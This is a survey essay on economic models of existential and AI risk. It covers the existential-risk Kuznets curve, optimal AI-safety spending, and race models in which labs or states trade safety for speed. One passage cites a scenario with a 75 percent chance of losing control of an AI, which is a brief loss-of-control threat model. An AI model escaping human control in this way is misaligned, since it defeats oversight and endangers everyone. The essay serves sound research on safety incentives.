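The wealth version of the hypothesis has a formal theory behind it, which economists first developed for pollution and later extended to disasters that could end civilisation.

### From pollution to extinction

*Are There Limits to Growth?* (Stokey, 1998) models a society that can choose between production methods, where dirtier methods yield more goods. A poor society uses the dirtiest method because it needs goods more than clean air, so its pollution rises with its output. Above a certain income, people value cleaner air more than the goods they would give up for it, and they start to switch to cleaner methods. Pollution then falls if extra consumption loses its value quickly enough as people grow richer. Whether growth can continue depends on whether investors still earn a steady return as pollution rules get stricter.

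In 2016 the economist Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to human life. In Jones's model, researchers look either for ideas that raise consumption or for ideas that save lives, and as society grows richer, more of the effort goes into saving lives. Aschenbrenner (2020) extended this to existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out or suffers an equally total and lasting disaster. In that model, a society divides its scientists between consumption and safety, and for moderate parameter values the risk rises and then falls. Aschenbrenner suggested that we may live in a "time of perils", when we are advanced enough to destroy ourselves but not rich enough to be willing to spend much on safety. In the same model, a catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research soon yields less and less.

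Trammell and Aschenbrenner replaced this model in 2024 with a simpler one, in which technology advances by itself and society chooses only how much consumption to give up for safety. In the new model, existential risk rises and then falls, a pattern they call the existential risk Kuznets curve.

### Deriving the curve

An imaginary planner chooses for the whole society. The level of technology, A, is the most the society could consume. It keeps a share x of this and gives up the rest, either by paying for safety or by banning something profitable but dangerous. Its consumption is

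C = Ax

and its hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β.

The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of the hazard. Because α is positive, better technology is more dangerous if x stays the same. Because β is greater than 1, each further sacrifice reduces the hazard by less than the one before.

β is also greater than α, and much depends on this. It means that a society can always make itself safer by holding its consumption constant and putting every gain from new technology into safety. If α is 1 and β is 2, an eightfold improvement in technology used in this way cuts the hazard rate to an eighth. If β were smaller than α, the hazard rate would rise even then, and only ever-falling consumption could hold it down.

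The remaining number, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, as η did in Pasten and Figueroa's condition for pollution. When consumption is C, an extra unit is worth C^(−γ). If γ is 2, doubling consumption cuts the value of another unit to a quarter of what it was.

The calculation below simplifies Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model by holding the value of the society's future, v, fixed. In the full model, v rises as technology improves.

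Giving up 1 percent of consumption costs an amount of welfare proportional to C × C^(−γ), or C^(1−γ). It also lowers the hazard rate by about β percent, which is worth an amount proportional to βδv. While technology is primitive the cost is larger than the benefit, so the planner gives up nothing. x stays at 1 and the hazard rate rises as A^α. Once the benefit has caught up with the cost, the planner gives up just enough to keep the two equal:

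C^(1−γ) = βδv.

Substituting the formulas for C and δ and solving for x shows that x now falls in proportion to

A^(−(α+γ−1)/(β+γ−1))

and that the hazard rate changes in proportion to

A^(−(γ−1)(β−α)/(β+γ−1)).

With α = 1 and β = γ = 2, the two exponents are −2/3 and −1/3. The table sets technology, consumption and the hazard rate to 1 at the turning point.

| Technology | Share consumed | Consumption | Hazard rate |
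|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 100% | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 25% | 2 | 1/2 |
| 64 | 6.25% | 4 | 1/4 |
| 512 | 1.6% | 8 | 1/8 |

Past the turning point, an eightfold rise in technology halves the hazard rate, even as consumption doubles. But the hazard rate falls much more slowly than it rose. It rose eightfold while technology grew eightfold, and technology then has to grow 512-fold to bring it back to its starting level. At 2 percent growth a year, the rise takes about 100 years and the fall about 310.

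A society that values its future more reaches the turning point earlier. With these exponents, a society that values its future four times as much starts making sacrifices at half the level of technology.

The hazard rate does not fall if γ is 1 or less. When γ is 1, giving up 1 percent of consumption reduces welfare by the same amount however rich people are, so the hazard rate stays at its peak. When γ is 0.5, the loss grows with wealth. If technology then rises eightfold, the planner gives up half of all possible consumption, and the hazard rate still doubles. Safety effort can therefore rise a great deal in this model without making society safer.

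In the full model, where v can rise too, the results for low γ are a little better but still end in disaster. At γ = 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/time. That is too slow, because the accumulated risk still grows without limit, like the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + .... When γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a constant above zero. A society has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics, so the condition is plausible for ordinary household consumption.

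### What the model assumes about effort

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the full model with technology growing at 2 percent a year. They suggest reading the first year as 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. On that reading, the hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year today and peaks in roughly 25 years, and civilisation has about a 65 percent chance of surviving from now on. They chose the parameters to produce today's hazard rate and a peak at about that date, so these figures are not forecasts. The simulation shows that a turning point is possible but gives no evidence about when one will come.

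They also point out that the society in the model makes no sacrifice for safety until the hazard rate peaks, whereas real societies already make some. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that about $100 million a year went specifically into reducing existential risk as of 2020. A small change to the model fixes this by assuming that the first safety measures are extremely effective for their cost. The planner then starts on them at once, and effort and risk rise together for a while. The wealth version is therefore compatible with a developer that invests in safety while it is still poor, as long as its effort keeps growing as it gets richer.

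The size of the sacrifice is harder to believe. The society in the table gives up three quarters of its possible consumption by the time technology has grown eightfold, and over 98 percent in the last row. Pollution control has been far cheaper. In *The Green Solow model*, Brock and Taylor describe how US emissions of one air pollutant fell by almost half, to about 17 million tons in 2001, while for much of that time the cost of pollution control stayed a small share of GDP, with little upward trend. They argue that theories based on ever stricter policy predict ever rising costs unless pollution control technology improves. If methods for making AI safe also get cheaper, risk could fall without safety taking a growing share of budgets.

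### Whether faster growth is safer

Much of the 2024 version is about how faster technological progress affects total risk. In the model, faster progress usually lowers the risk, because society spends less time at each dangerous stage and sooner becomes rich enough to pay for safety. In the simulation, jumping ten years ahead today raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask instead which rate of technological growth minimizes total risk. They conclude that this rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below it, faster growth raises consumption and lowers total risk, so there is no trade-off between consumption and safety. They also argue more directly against models in which a society that stops developing technology is perfectly safe, which is true only if its existing technology poses no danger.

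Both versions distinguish state risk, which comes from having a dangerous technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing a new one. If every experiment carries a fixed chance of disaster, running the same experiments sooner does not change the total risk. But running many at once may make each more dangerous, and faster growth would then add to transition risk. In that case, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), there may be a limit to how fast a society should grow, but the safest growth rate stays above zero "as long as there is any state risk at all".

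A participant in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that stagnation might be better if the risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer that a society stuck at any positive hazard rate will eventually suffer a catastrophe, but that can take a long time. At 0.1 percent a year, a stagnant society would take about 430 years to accumulate as much risk as the simulated society faces in its whole future. Even in the simulation, stagnation is safer until the hazard rate falls back to today's level. Someone who cares mainly about the next few decades could therefore accept the model and still prefer to wait.

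The argument for speed also assumes that safety keeps pace with growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve with time, regardless of how fast the society grows. The hazard rate is A × (1+t)^(−2), where t is time. If A grows as the square root of 1+t, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If A grows as (1+t)^1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. A follower that catches up by copying a rival's capabilities, while its safety research proceeds at the old speed, would be in much the same position as the faster-growing society.

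### How much it would be worth spending on AI risk

*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates what a society should pay even if its members care only about their own lives. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million. By that standard, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States effectively gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

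The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1−s) = η × δ × V.

In this equation, η is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent (Pasten and Figueroa use η for something else), δ is the probability of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones's cautious values for η, δ and V are 0.01, 1 percent and 180, which give 1.8 percent.

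The main calculation assumes that, without any spending, there is a 1 percent risk of extinction, which comes all at once at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. By the same formula, this lowers the risk only from 1 percent to about 0.67 percent. The spending is still worthwhile because the lives at stake are worth so much more than the lost consumption.

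If the initial risk or the value of a life is half as large, the best share falls to 8.3 percent. Jones also drew the uncertain parameters at random many times and found that the best share averaged more than 8 percent. For most of the combinations considered, Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified even without counting future generations. Spending nothing is best in some cases, mainly where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

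Jones's equation also implies that growing richer can greatly raise the share of income a society should spend on reducing the risk, but mainly near the point where such spending starts to be worthwhile. In the original case, the society should spend 15.8 percent. If its income were halved while the risk, the effect of each dollar and the value of the future stayed the same, it should spend only about 1 percent, and if its income were slightly lower still, it should spend nothing. If its income were instead doubled, the share would rise only to about 17.6 percent.

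*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes that nobody has measured how far safety research lowers the hazard rate, so any figure for how much risk a dollar removes is a guess. If spending a year's GDP on safety would remove far less than half of the removable risk, the best share of GDP to spend on it could be much smaller, and a poor society would have a good reason to wait.

These figures also describe what a society should spend, and actual spending is much lower. One percent of US GDP is about $280 billion a year, thousands of times Ord's estimate of spending on existential risks of every kind. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think Ord's figure is probably far too low for their purposes, since it leaves out consumption lost to regulation and work that also prevents smaller disasters. But even if it were a hundred times too low, the gap would be very large. Rich societies have evidently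 not been following the planner's rule, so the models can't be read as describing how wealth changes behaviour.

### Technology as the source of risk

The philosopher David Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the view that humanity is passing through a temporary time of perils, but he rejects the argument. As *Summary: High risk, low reward* explains, Thorstad objects that risk in the 2020 model comes from consumption, while the most worrying real risks plausibly come from technology. Consuming less would make a society safer in the model, but it would not get rid of engineered viruses or dangerous AI.

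Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their later model avoids this objection. In it, the hazard rate rises with technology even if the share consumed stays the same, and under the right conditions the planner still brings it down. This answers the objection as Thorstad put it. However, the crux is now whether safety measures can keep up with risk, rather than where risk comes from, and the new model assumes that they can. It sets β greater than α, so a rich enough society can always buy its way to lower risk. If some future technology is so dangerous that no affordable sacrifice can contain it, the hazard rate never starts to fall.

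### Fear of rivals

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, raised a different objection in the discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019). Countries may take risks because they fear falling behind each other, as in an arms race, and that fear can persist at any level of wealth.

Suppose the planner's rule also counts the ground a country loses to its rival. At the turning point, let giving up 1 percent of consumption lower the country's welfare by two units through lost consumption and one unit through lost ground. With γ = 2, a tenfold rise in consumption cuts the first loss to 0.2 units. If the second stays at one unit, the total falls from 3 to 1.2, and the hazard rate the country accepts falls to 40 percent of its peak. However rich the country becomes, the hazard rate never falls below a third of its peak. Because it no longer approaches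 zero, a catastrophe is certain in the long run. If losing to a rival becomes more harmful as weapons or AI improve, the hazard rate may start to rise again.

Richer rivals also have more to lose from a shared disaster, so they may be more willing to agree on limits. A model with one planner cannot support that claim, because it does not include bargaining. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their results assume good policy. They write that slowing technology could reduce the total risk if policy failures are severe and last long enough. A permanent race would be a failure of that kind. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models rival firms and finds that giving each firm more resources can raise or lower the risk, depending on the size of the market.

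### From one planner to two companies

In these models, growing richer is a good reason to spend more on safety if extra consumption loses its value quickly, sacrifices can offset the dangers of new technology, and whoever decides bears the loss from a catastrophe. The first condition is reasonable for households but doubtful for an AI company, so the wealth version could be true of countries but not of companies. Shareholders may value the company's second billion dollars of profit nearly as much as its first, which corresponds to a γ close to 0. In the simplified model with α = 1 and β = 2, such a company keeps its safety share almost constant as its technology improves, and the hazard rate rises nearly in proportion to its technology. In the full model, the company's future is worth more as it grows, which stops the hazard rate from rising but does not make it fall.

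The timing may also be different for a company close to a major advance. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power between making its AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. Over 18 months, the AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. The scenario assumes a 75 percent chance of losing control of the AI if the lab gives safety only 5 percent of its computing power throughout. If the lab takes computing power from customers to give safety a constant 14.8 percent, the chance falls to about 58 percent. If it gives safety 25.8 percent early on and then goes back to 5 percent, the chance falls to about 52 percent, with the same loss to customers.

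The growth models favour later safety spending, but in Gan's model early research does better because it protects every later AI model. In Gan's model, customers' losses count the same at every date, and the danger ends when the advance is complete. Safety research depends on its share of computing power, so a lab cannot make up for a late start just by having more chips. A lab in this position would be wrong to follow the Kuznets pattern and wait until it was richer.

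The planners in these models have no competitors, so they can't be ahead or behind. If Alder and Birch each followed the planner's rule, neither would change its safety effort just because Birch overtook Alder. But at any one date, the company with the better technology would probably give up more for safety, and an observer could mistake this for an effect of being ahead. An effect of position can only appear in a model with at least two decision-makers, where what each loses by being cautious depends on how close the other is.

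## Race models in which safety depends on the size of the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. A team can go faster by skimping on precautions, so how careful it can be and still win depends on how close its rivals are. Later models add luck, secrecy and the option to wait. The follower behaves differently from model to model, but the size of the gap matters in all of them.

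### How careful a leader can be and still win

Each team has a capability, c, which it cannot change, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Choosing full safety rather than none lowers a team's score by one, so a team that is one unit ahead in capability could choose full safety and still match the score of a rival that chose none.

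A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The enmity e is how much a team loses when a rival wins instead. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that Alder leads Birch by Δ and that both know it. If Alder chooses safety level s, Birch can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e)s to it, because Alder's AI succeeds with probability s. Or it can overtake Alder by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ. Birch accepts defeat if

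s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s,

which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e. Alder wants to win with the safest AI it can, so it chooses the highest safety level that does not tempt Birch to overtake:

s = Δ/e if Δ is less than e, and s = 1 otherwise.

Let enmity be 0.5, Alder's capability 1.5 and Birch's 1.4. The gap is 0.1, so Alder's safety level is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the chance of a disaster is 80 percent. To match Alder's score of 1.3, Birch would have to cut its own safety level to 0.1. Winning at that level would give Birch an expected payoff of 0.1, the same as it gets by losing, so it has no reason to overtake. If Birch's capability is only 1.1, the gap is 0.4, Alder's safety level rises to 0.8, and the chance of a disaster falls to 20 percent. With a gap of 0.5 or more, Alder takes every precaution.

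Enmity is therefore the size of lead at which the leader becomes fully safe. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use this to support a proposal that AI developers promise to donate a share of enormous profits. A winner that gives away part of the prize gains less over its rivals, which lowers enmity. Suppose the companies pledge half of the prize, and each thinks that money going to the chosen causes is 20 percent as bad as a disaster. By their formula, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28, and Alder, still 0.1 ahead, raises its safety level from 0.2 to 0.36. But if the companies think the donations are worthless, the pledge has no effect.

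The follower's safety level is 1 − e times the leader's. This result comes from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), whose more general model includes this one as a limiting case. In the example, Birch chooses a safety level of 0.1 when it is 0.1 behind and 0.4 when it is 0.4 behind. Birch loses in both cases, but these choices make its score equal to Alder's, so Alder would lose if it were any more careful.

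Across a series of races in which Birch is progressively stronger, its safety level falls from 0.5 when it is 0.5 behind Alder to 0.1 when it is 0.1 behind, and to zero at a tie. It then rises to 0.2 when Birch is 0.1 ahead and to 1 when Birch is 0.5 ahead. The risk from Birch's AI rises as Birch catches up, peaks at the tie, and falls once Birch leads, as in the safety Kuznets curve. Alder becomes steadily less careful as Birch approaches, even though Alder is still in first place.

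These are separate races, since teams in the model choose once and never change places. The model also leaves out any danger that comes from capability itself. A strong team and a weak team with the same safety level are equally likely to cause a disaster, so more safety always means less risk, unlike in the earlier example of Birch's hazard rate. The result that a tie makes disaster certain is hard to believe, and it depends on assuming that the slightest difference in score decides the race.

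### When the better team can lose

Emery-Xu and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, two states race to develop a dangerous military technology, and the one with the lower score sometimes wins by luck. A parameter m, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a difference in scores affects who wins. If one state's score is 0.1 higher, it wins 62 percent of the time when m is 5, 73 percent of the time when m is 10, and almost always when m is very large.

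The model has no general formula for the two safety levels, but its assumptions imply that each state's best choice, when it is below 1, satisfies

s = (1 − e) × (the rival's safety level) + 1/(m × the rival's chance of winning).

Two equally capable states each win half the time, so both choose s = 2/(m × e). With m at 5 and enmity (e) at 0.9, s is 0.44. Without luck, s would be zero. The table gives solutions for the same enmity and several lead sizes.

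| Lead | Leader's safety, no luck | Follower's safety, no luck | Leader's safety, m = 5 | Follower's safety, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.35 |

When luck also affects who wins, a leader that is 0.1 ahead is only slightly more careful than its follower, though a leader with a wide lead is still very careful. The follower becomes less careful as it falls further behind. A state suffers from its own unsafe technology only if it wins, so a state that will probably lose has little to lose by taking risks. This is consistent with Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory race, in which people who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. The chance of a disaster nevertheless falls from 56 percent at a tie to 15 percent with a lead of 0.9, because the leader is more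 careful and also wins more often.

Whether being behind makes followers neglect safety therefore depends on how much luck affects the race. A follower is least careful when it is about to catch up if luck plays no role, but when it is far behind if luck plays a moderate role. The second result is closer to the position version of the hypothesis.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a corner is more likely to bring victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that races become more decisive as researchers learn what will work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the critical mass for an atomic bomb ranged from 1 pound of uranium-235 to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and it later went ahead with the first test although the physicist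 Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The war had also become much more intense by then, so we can't tell from this example whether decisiveness or fear of Germany made the United States less cautious. But if the argument is right, an AI company could keep the same lead and still become less careful as the goal gets closer.

In the basic model, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster, which describes AI poorly because followers also release powerful systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous when the loser's technology can cause a disaster too. The loser usually takes less care, and each state has less reason to be careful because its own caution removes only part of the risk. A careful leader therefore protects the world less than the table shows.

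### Why more information can raise the risk

A leading developer has to know how far ahead it is before it can use its lead for safety. But Armstrong and colleagues find that publishing everyone's capabilities can make the race less safe.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and their capabilities are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, each expects to win half the time. Cutting safety by 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by 0.005, which adds 0.005 × s to its expected value, where s is its safety level. But the cut also makes its AI less safe in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which reduces its expected value by 0.005. The gain is smaller than the loss unless s is 1, so both teams choose full safety and the chance of a disaster is zero.

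If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks because they expect to be behind. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/2, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak, and the chance of a disaster is 33 percent. If both capabilities are public, the chance is 42 percent, because the winner is reckless whenever the other team is close, which happens more often than both teams being weak.

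The ranking of the three information conditions by risk can change. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, so that cutting corners matters more than skill, the chance of a disaster is 50 percent with no information, 67 percent with public information and 78 percent with private information.

The private case also makes the two versions of the hypothesis harder to tell apart. A team that cannot see its rivals becomes more careful as its own capability grows, because greater capability means that it is probably ahead. If Birch doubled its capability and its safety level doubled too, an observer would take this as support for the wealth version, even though Birch would only have been using its own capability to guess whether it was ahead. To separate the two explanations, the observer would need to know what Birch believed about Alder.

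Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two opposite effects of learning a rival's capability. If states discover that they are far apart, they compete less, but if they discover that they are close, they cut safety sharply to win. In their simulations with enmity at 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only if the decisiveness of the race, m, is above about 6. In less decisive races, the first effect is larger, so public information makes the race safer.

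The paper illustrates the danger of private information with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly, behaving like a follower while it was in the lead. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The paper's example of the opposite danger is the public launch of Sputnik in 1957, which showed the United States that it was slightly behind. The United States launched its own satellite four months later.

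Both cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues use them as illustrations, not as a test. In both, governments sped up, which is weaker evidence than a record of the precautions they skipped. The missile race does show that a leader's behaviour depends on how large it thinks its lead is.

Actors can also choose what to reveal. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability and decides whether to warn the public. A warning helps others defend themselves, but a rival can infer from it that the laboratory has made progress. When Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, it warned people about a danger and also showed competitors what it could build.

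Suppose 60 percent of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, meaning that they have reached an important milestone that a rival could still match. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory's payoff falls by 3 units and any other laboratory's by 1. Issuing a warning raises a laboratory's payoff by 2.3 units, but preparing it lowers the payoff by an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The rival speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 40 percent chance that the laboratory is advanced. By Ding's formulas, the rival then speeds up after half of all warnings. Advanced laboratories warn in only 8 percent of cases and the others in 18 percent, because a faster rival harms the advanced ones more.

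If a subsidy doubles the benefit of warning, both kinds of laboratory warn twice as often, but the rival now speeds up after every warning. Ding also shows that if a laboratory warns only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, its warnings reduce the risk overall, even though they make the rival speed up. A large enough subsidy can remove that guarantee, since laboratories may then issue warnings that do more harm than good.

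All of this assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the lead were insurmountable, the laboratory would have a reason to reveal it, because the news would discourage the rival. A laboratory with a narrow lead may therefore keep quiet about dangers that one with a wide lead would announce. Fudenberg and Koh find that keeping capabilities secret makes it harder for firms to hold back together.

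### Followers that wait and followers that gamble

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and colleagues ask when a state will deploy a technology before it has learned how to reduce the risks. States in their model can wait, so a follower can decline to race without immediately losing.

If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower in this model does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A weak follower is therefore safe even if it spends nothing on safety. It becomes dangerous when it catches up, which is the reverse of the safety Kuznets curve.

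If the states are very hostile and the follower is fairly close behind, the follower cuts corners to "gamble for advantage". In that case, the shared risk falls if the follower catches up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, disaster becomes more likely as the gap closes.

The models probably differ because they make different assumptions about what the follower gains from taking a risk. In the earlier model the race ends when one team wins, so when teams are tied, even the smallest cut in safety decides the winner. In Stafford and colleagues' model the risky technology gives a state that is behind a way to improve its position, so a state that has already caught up presumably has less reason to use it. The earlier model is the better guide if one AI breakthrough settles the competition. If companies or countries expect to compete for many years, a hostile follower may well take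 fewer risks once it has caught up.

Sharing technology with a follower might reduce the risk if the follower is close and hostile, but might increase it if the follower is weak and content to wait. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models an agreement in which the follower gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leading are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is "neither too large nor too small".

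The leader keeps to the bargain because the follower threatens to start racing again if the leader stops sharing. A follower that is very far behind presumably cannot make that threat, so the leader has little reason to keep sharing. A wide lead may make a leader more careful about its own systems but also make an agreement with the follower harder to sustain.

### A Frontrunner, a Laggard and a choice to pause

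*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that might develop superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work. One country, the Frontrunner, is more capable than the other, the Laggard. Each either races, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which removes that risk but makes it less likely to win. The 15 percent is a rough estimate from surveys of AI researchers.

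A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. W corresponds to enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A catastrophe is worth −C to both countries, so if C is 3, a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival, but here it can be far worse.

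Each country has two thresholds for C. Above its cooperation threshold, it pauses if its rival pauses. Above its unilateral threshold, it pauses even if its rival races. Let s be the safety level of a country that races (0.85 here), σ the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and q the rival's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice. With B = (1 − s)/σ, the thresholds are

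cooperation: W × (1 − exp(−B)) × q/(1 − s) − 1

unilateral: s × W × (exp(B) − 1) × q/(1 − s) − 1.

If W is 1 and σ is 0.1, the two thresholds are about 5.18q − 1 and 19.73q − 1. The formulas are the same for both countries except for the value of q. As the lead grows, the Frontrunner's thresholds fall because the Laggard is less likely to win, and the Laggard's thresholds rise because the Frontrunner is more likely to win.

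The thresholds define four cases, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. In Preemption, both countries race. In Trust, they may both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do. In Subversion, the Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The table gives the values of C for each world.

| Lead | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
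|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | Never | Never | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

If both countries think that C is 2, they can both pause at a tie, provided they trust each other. With a lead of 0.1, the Frontrunner would still pause if the Laggard did, but the Laggard races whatever the Frontrunner does, so both race. With a lead of 0.2, the Frontrunner is secure enough to pause alone. Here a narrow lead is worse than no lead, because it rules out a mutual pause without making the Frontrunner secure enough to pause alone.

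Subversion, in which the leader is careful and the follower accepts more risk, is the closest any of these models comes to the position version of the hypothesis. But even there the follower still takes precautions. It races with a safety level of 0.85, and Roussel and colleagues describe racing as development with standard safety. If both countries think a catastrophe would be bad enough, the follower pauses as well, however far behind it is. With the numbers in the table, a C of 4.2 is always enough to make the follower pause if the leader does.

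More uncertainty about how to build superintelligence makes pausing easier. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the two thresholds at a tie fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. This is because a country gains less from cutting corners when speed is less certain to win, much as with luck in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

Roussel and colleagues present the model as a case for a moratorium on superintelligence, but when both countries pause in the model, development continues and one of them wins safely. The model therefore compares a careful race with a careless one. A real moratorium would remove the prize as well as the danger, so a Frontrunner that expects to win a careful race might refuse to join it. Each country also has only two options, so neither can slightly increase its safety effort while continuing development.

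### Predictions for leaders and followers

The table compares the models. The first row assumes that luck plays no part and everyone knows everyone's capability, and its safety level for the follower comes from Emery-Xu and colleagues. The second and fourth rows use the parameters from the earlier examples.

| Model | Distant follower | Close follower | Narrow leader | Wide leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
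| Armstrong and colleagues | Some safety, unless enmity is total | Almost none | Little, unless enmity is low | Full safety |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues, with luck | Slightly less than a close follower | A moderate amount | Slightly more than the follower | Nearly full safety |
| Stafford and colleagues | Does not use the risky technology | Cuts corners if very hostile, otherwise waits | At risk from a hostile follower | Little risk from a weak follower |
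| Roussel and colleagues | Races unless catastrophe is about four times as bad as winning is good | Races, or pauses if it trusts the leader | Races, or pauses if it trusts the follower | Pauses even if the follower races |
| Ding | News of the leader's progress discourages it | May speed up after the leader's warning | Withholds some warnings | Has less reason to withhold them |

In most rows, a narrow leader resembles the follower just behind it more than it resembles a leader far ahead, which fits Dafoe's account of competitive pressure. So if a company overtakes its rival by a few weeks and does not become more careful, that is not evidence against the position version. It is more useful to compare the same company with a narrow lead and with a wide one.

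The models do not generally support the claim that only leaders invest in safety. The one exception is a race with no luck and total enmity, in which the follower's safety level is zero. Even a moderate amount of luck raises that level above zero. With m at 5 and enmity at 1, the follower's safety level never falls below 0.2, because the follower might win and would then face the consequences of what it had built.

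In all of these models except Stafford and colleagues', the lead is fixed before developers decide how careful to be, and they decide only once. In practice, a leader that spends six months on safety may lose six months of its lead, so it also has to consider how much will remain and what its rival will do in the meantime.

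## Race models with shared risk, more rivals and the option to slow down

Fudenberg and Koh's model comes closest to the safety Kuznets curve because its firms can change speed at any time and respond to what their rival does.

### A leader that can stop and wait

Two firms each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A year of racing adds one unit to a firm's capability. The capability frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g below 1. Disaster is possible only while the frontier is above the threshold, and the hazard may grow with the gap between them.

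In the pacing equilibrium, the follower always races. Only the frontier is dangerous, so the follower gains profit without adding risk until it catches up. If it slowed down, the leader would also have to wait longer for it and would be less willing to wait.

The leader chooses how far above the threshold to race, which may be zero, and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. A short race can be worthwhile if the hazard is tiny just above the threshold and grows from there. If safety catches up first, the leader advances with it at speed g until the follower catches up too, and from then on the two firms hold back together.

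Alder, as the leader, would therefore pause while Birch raced, much as the position version of the hypothesis predicts. But Birch would slow down once it drew level, without needing to be ahead, and its earlier racing would create no risk in this model.

### Why leading is not enough

Whether the firms hold back depends on how the hazard compares with the profit from going faster. A firm's profit is proportional to

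exp(αA − βB),

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if both advance. Racing adds 1 − g more capability a year than pacing does. If both firms race, each one's profit therefore grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β) a year. If the rival races whatever happens, a firm that races too gains (1 − g)α.

These two amounts are the cutoffs in the model's main result. When the hazard is below the first, two firms that are level cannot keep pacing forever, because either would gain by racing. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above the second, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

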